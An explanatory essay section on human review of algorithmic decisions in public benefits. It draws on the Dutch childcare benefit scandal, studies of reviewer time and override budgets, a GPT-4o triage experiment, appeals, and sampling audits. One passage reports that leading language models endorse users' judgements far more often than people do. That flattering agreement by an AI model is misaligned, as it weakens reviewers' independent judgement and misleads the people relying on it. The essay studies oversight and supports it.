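The Netherlands refunds part of what parents pay for childcare, up to 96% for families on low incomes. In 2013 the tax authorities, who run the scheme, adopted a model that scored applications for the risk of error or fraud. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the model used Dutch citizenship as an input and gave higher scores to applicants without it. When the model selected a family, the authorities stopped its payments and an official reviewed the case by hand. The official received no information about why the score was high, according to Amnesty International's *Dutch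 childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021).

The official therefore had to look for an unknown fault, and under the rules almost any fault was enough for the authorities to reclaim all the benefit a family had received, which might be tens of thousands of euros. Examples included a missing signature or a late payment of the parent's own share. Parents who asked what was wrong with their papers often got no answer, so they could not send the document that would have cleared them. The authorities also had to recover enough money to cover the cost of their fraud detection, which gave them a reason to pursue families whether or not the accusations were true. The scandal harmed tens of thousands of parents and children, and the government resigned over it in January 2021.

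Amnesty International attributes only part of this to the model. Better information helps only if the reviewer is allowed to act on it. An official who learned that a family's score was high because of its nationality might have discounted the score, but the family would still have lost its benefit because of the missing signature.

Withholding the reason for a flag from a reviewer can be reasonable. British officials who check requests for Universal Credit advances do not know which ones a model selected, so they can judge each file as if nobody had looked at it before. The Dutch officials, however, knew that the score was high but not why, which gave them good reason to keep looking until they found a problem.

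### Time and the freedom to disagree

The careful reviewer needs 100 hours to phone 1,000 claimants at six minutes a call, and removes 170 errors, or about one every 35 minutes. An agency that allows 18 seconds a file has set aside five hours for the same 1,000 claimants.

Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of 82 student answers, about 15 seconds an answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to work out what kinds of mistake the system tended to make, or to concentrate on borderline marks. The study was qualitative, so it is better evidence of what such work feels like than of how many errors people catch.

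A reviewer with enough time may still hesitate if every override needs a supervisor's approval or uses up a place in a scarce programme. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, treat overrides as a budget. A caseworker has a fixed number of them to last a fixed number of periods. In each period, the caseworker sees how much good an override would do and either uses one or saves it. The best policy is to override only if

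gain from overriding now ≥ value of having one more override later

Suppose that a caseworker has one override left for two households, one today and one next week. For next week's household, the standard rule has a 50% chance of being right, in which case an override would gain nothing. There is a 25% chance that an override would gain 2 and a 25% chance that it would gain 10. Saving the override is therefore worth

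0.5 × 0 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 10 = 3

If an override would gain only 2 for today's household, the caseworker should let the decision stand, despite knowing that it is wrong.

Pokharel and colleagues also prove that, for many common distributions of gains, making every gain ten times larger would not change how often the caseworker overrides, because the value of waiting grows by the same factor. The best strategy depends on how unequal the gains are. The caseworker does better to save overrides if a few cases matter far more than the rest, and to use them early if all cases matter about equally.

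The researchers compared this model with records from homelessness services in St. Louis, where caseworkers place households in emergency shelter or in scarcer transitional housing. They reconstructed the usual rule from past placements and counted departures from it as overrides. Caseworkers' overrides shifted towards a type of housing when people had recently moved out of it. Caseworkers also overrode the rule most often on Mondays and early in the financial year. The researchers acknowledge that staffing and the timing of new arrivals could explain the calendar pattern. Still, a household's chance of an exception seems to have depended partly on whether a bed was free that week.

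### Which cases reach the reviewer

Many organisations have people review only the cases the software is unsure about. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) shows how much the selection of these cases can depend on technical details. Yorke had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, sort 1,200 questions to the British prime minister into 21 policy topics, using eight reasonable set-ups. For instance, one left out the default's worked examples, and another had the model reason step by step before answering. All eight were about equally accurate, agreeing with human coders on 68.2% to 70.3% of the questions.

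Yorke then applied the same rule to each set-up. An answer would go to a person if the model's confidence score was below 0.99. The rule would have sent 0.9% of the answers to a person under one set-up and 41.0% under another. At those rates, an agency with 100,000 claims a year would send 900 files to a person under the first set-up and 41,000 under the second.

With the default set-up, the rule picked out 36.0% of the answers, and the rest were 83.6% accurate, compared with 69.6% overall. With step-by-step reasoning, it picked out almost nothing, and accuracy among the rest hardly changed. This may be partly because the program read the score before the model had reached its final answer. The result is therefore weak evidence about language models in general, but an agency could make the same mistake without noticing, because the overall accuracy would look normal. Yorke's study did not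 involve reviewers, so it cannot show how many errors they would have caught.

An agency could instead run several set-ups and send a person the cases where their answers differ. In Yorke's data, all eight set-ups gave the same answer to 908 questions, but on 191 of these, about one in five, that answer differed from the human coders' answer. The coders may sometimes have been wrong, but eight versions of one model can easily make the same mistake.

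Neither method would help with the 1,000 identical claims. Any rule that sorts claims by their records must send all of them to the reviewer, send none, or choose at random. To do better, the agency needs information from outside the record, such as an objection from the claimant.

### Why a low override rate proves little

Agencies can easily count overrides, but the override rate can be a misleading measure of whether review works. If, for example, the software at each of three agencies refuses 1,000 claims and the reviewer at each overrides 30 of those refusals, all three have an override rate of 3%.

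| Agency | Sound claims among the refusals | Claims the reviewer grants | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern | 30 | 30 sound | 0 |
| Central | 300 | 30 sound | 270 |
| Southern | 300 | 9 sound, 21 unsound | 312 |

The Northern agency has good software and an excellent reviewer, who rarely overrides it because there is little to correct. Every override by the Central agency's reviewer is correct, but the reviewer misses nine in ten of the sound claims. The Southern agency's reviewer does no better than picking files at random. The override rate could also be low because overrides are costly, as in Pokharel and colleagues' model.

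A high override rate is no more informative than a low one. The careful reviewer overrides 31% of refusals and the hasty one 43%. Most of the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city often overrode their tool and did worse than it would have alone. Green notes that some European guidance treats a decision as automated if the reviewer agrees with the software too often. Near-total agreement is a reasonable cause for an inspection, but a target for overrides would reward hasty reviewers.

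### Checking the refusals

To tell the three agencies apart, someone has to investigate a random sample of the claims that stayed refused. The careful reviewer leaves 690 refusals, of which 60 (9%) are wrong, while the hasty reviewer leaves 570, of which 150 (26%) are wrong. A sample of 100 from each would usually show the difference. The investigators also need to sample the claims that each reviewer granted, or they will reward a reviewer who grants everything.

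American states already check samples of refused food assistance applications. This sampling measures errors well but corrects only the sampled cases, unless the agency uses the results to change the form, the rule or the training.

An agency could also plant refusals it knows to be wrong among the cases people review. People often miss what they rarely see, which is a good reason to think this would help. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in images that resembled luggage X-rays. When half the images contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7% of the tools. When one in 100 did, they missed 30%. Someone who reviews the decisions of good software also rarely sees an error. Airports use planted images to keep their X-ray screeners alert, but there seems to be no published trial of planted errors in benefit decisions.

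Such tests would be harder to arrange there. A planted file in which the doctor's letter contradicts the refusal tests whether the reviewer reads the file. But reading the file would not be enough in Novak's case, because the refused shift is not in it. To test whether reviewers call claimants, the agency would need someone to answer the phone as the claimant.

### Changing how reviewers work

Asking people to make a preliminary decision before they see the software's answer has had some success, and Green counts it among the more promising ideas. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an experiment Green cites, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that such designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did. But participants liked these designs least, and an office under pressure might soon drop them. The Kenyan clinics got a similar benefit with less effort because their program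 gave no response until the clinician had written something down.

Another option is to give advice only where it is likely to help. McLaughlin and Spiess asked people online to make 25 imaginary hiring decisions, with recommendations from different algorithms. An ordinary algorithm recommends whatever it predicts is best. The most successful algorithm took account of how people would respond, assuming that they follow advice only when unsure. People using it did better than people alone or any of the algorithms alone. However, the task was artificial, and the people and the algorithm each had information that the other lacked, so one would expect cooperation to help.

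The evidence that explanations help reviewers is poor. Green cites experiments in which explanations led people to trust wrong recommendations more, and others in which people who could see how a model worked were worse at noticing its mistakes. Explanations also did little to help the clinicians who looked at chest X-rays with a biased model. An explanation sent to Novak instead might help more, because she could reply that the doctor's letter was on its way.

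Training helps somewhat, but studies have found automation bias even in people who had been trained and explicitly told to verify the system's output. The Pakistani doctors had completed 20 hours of training and still followed bad advice.

### Who appeals

Claimants decide to appeal because of something they know about their case. This can make even the hasty reviewer useful, although the same reviewer made matters much worse by looking at every claim. Suppose 20% of the people with sound claims appeal and 5% of the others do. The reviewer then sees 60 sound claims and 35 unsound ones. Granting 50% of the sound claims and 40% of the unsound ones corrects 30 errors and adds 14, so the total falls from 300 to 284.

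The careful reviewer would reduce the total only to about 256, because 240 people with sound claims never appealed. Past a certain point, an agency gains more by getting such people to appeal than by improving its reviewers.

Few people appeal. In the Medicare figures given earlier, people appealed fewer than one in five refusals, though the figures do not show whether those who didn't appeal had good claims. Green argues that many people lack the means or knowledge to appeal, and that a successful appeal can come too late to prevent harm. Twelve of the policies in Green's survey nevertheless give people a right to human intervention after an automated decision.

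The closest good evidence concerns applications rather than appeals. In *Who Is Screened Out?* (2019), Manasi Deshpande and Yue Li studied the closure of local US Social Security Administration offices that helped people claim disability benefits. The number of recipients in the surrounding areas fell by 16%, with the largest drops among people with little education and those with moderately severe conditions. If appeals work the same way, the people who give up are not mainly those with the weakest claims. But appeals differ in that a refusal may make some people angry enough to persist.

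The Dutch parents faced both obstacles. Many did not know what they were supposed to have done wrong, and until late 2019 the highest administrative court, the Council of State, accepted the tax authorities' strict reading of the law. DutchNews.nl (2024) reports that a later inquiry criticised the Council of State and recommended that more people qualify for legal aid. A lawyer could have helped parents find out what was missing from their file. But until the court changed its view, a lawyer could have done much less about the rule that a missing signature meant losing the entire benefit.

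### The people around the reviewer

Most of these remedies treat review as an interaction between one person and a screen, which Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* is too narrow. On this relational view, professionals develop both expertise and the ability to oversee a system by working with other people, rather than carrying a stock of knowledge from one office to another. Banks particularly mentions relationships with colleagues, the system's developers, and the people whom the decisions affect.

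Reviewers need colleagues who will disagree with them. Banks worries that professionals who get a confident answer from a machine will stop asking their colleagues. She cites a study in which leading language models endorsed users' judgements 49% more often than people did, and users preferred the models that did so. Reviewers also need developers, because they cannot fix a recurring error alone. If the officer in Novak's agency noticed that code 30 covered both bored workers and carers, only someone who could change the form could prevent the next mistake.

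The Dutch case suggests adding managers to the list, because they decide how long a review may take and whether the office must recover money to justify its budget.

Testing Banks's theory would require checking whether reviewers who talk to one another catch more errors. One sign in its favour is that the people who checked exam marks for Faas and colleagues wanted to confer with other reviewers. But reviewers can also pass on bad habits to one another, and having many colleagues did not ensure that the Dutch officials corrected errors.

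In Novak's case, a conversation would have been enough. She had already told the caseworker by telephone about her father and the refused shift, but those facts were missing from her record. An officer with time to ask could have learned them in a minute or two.
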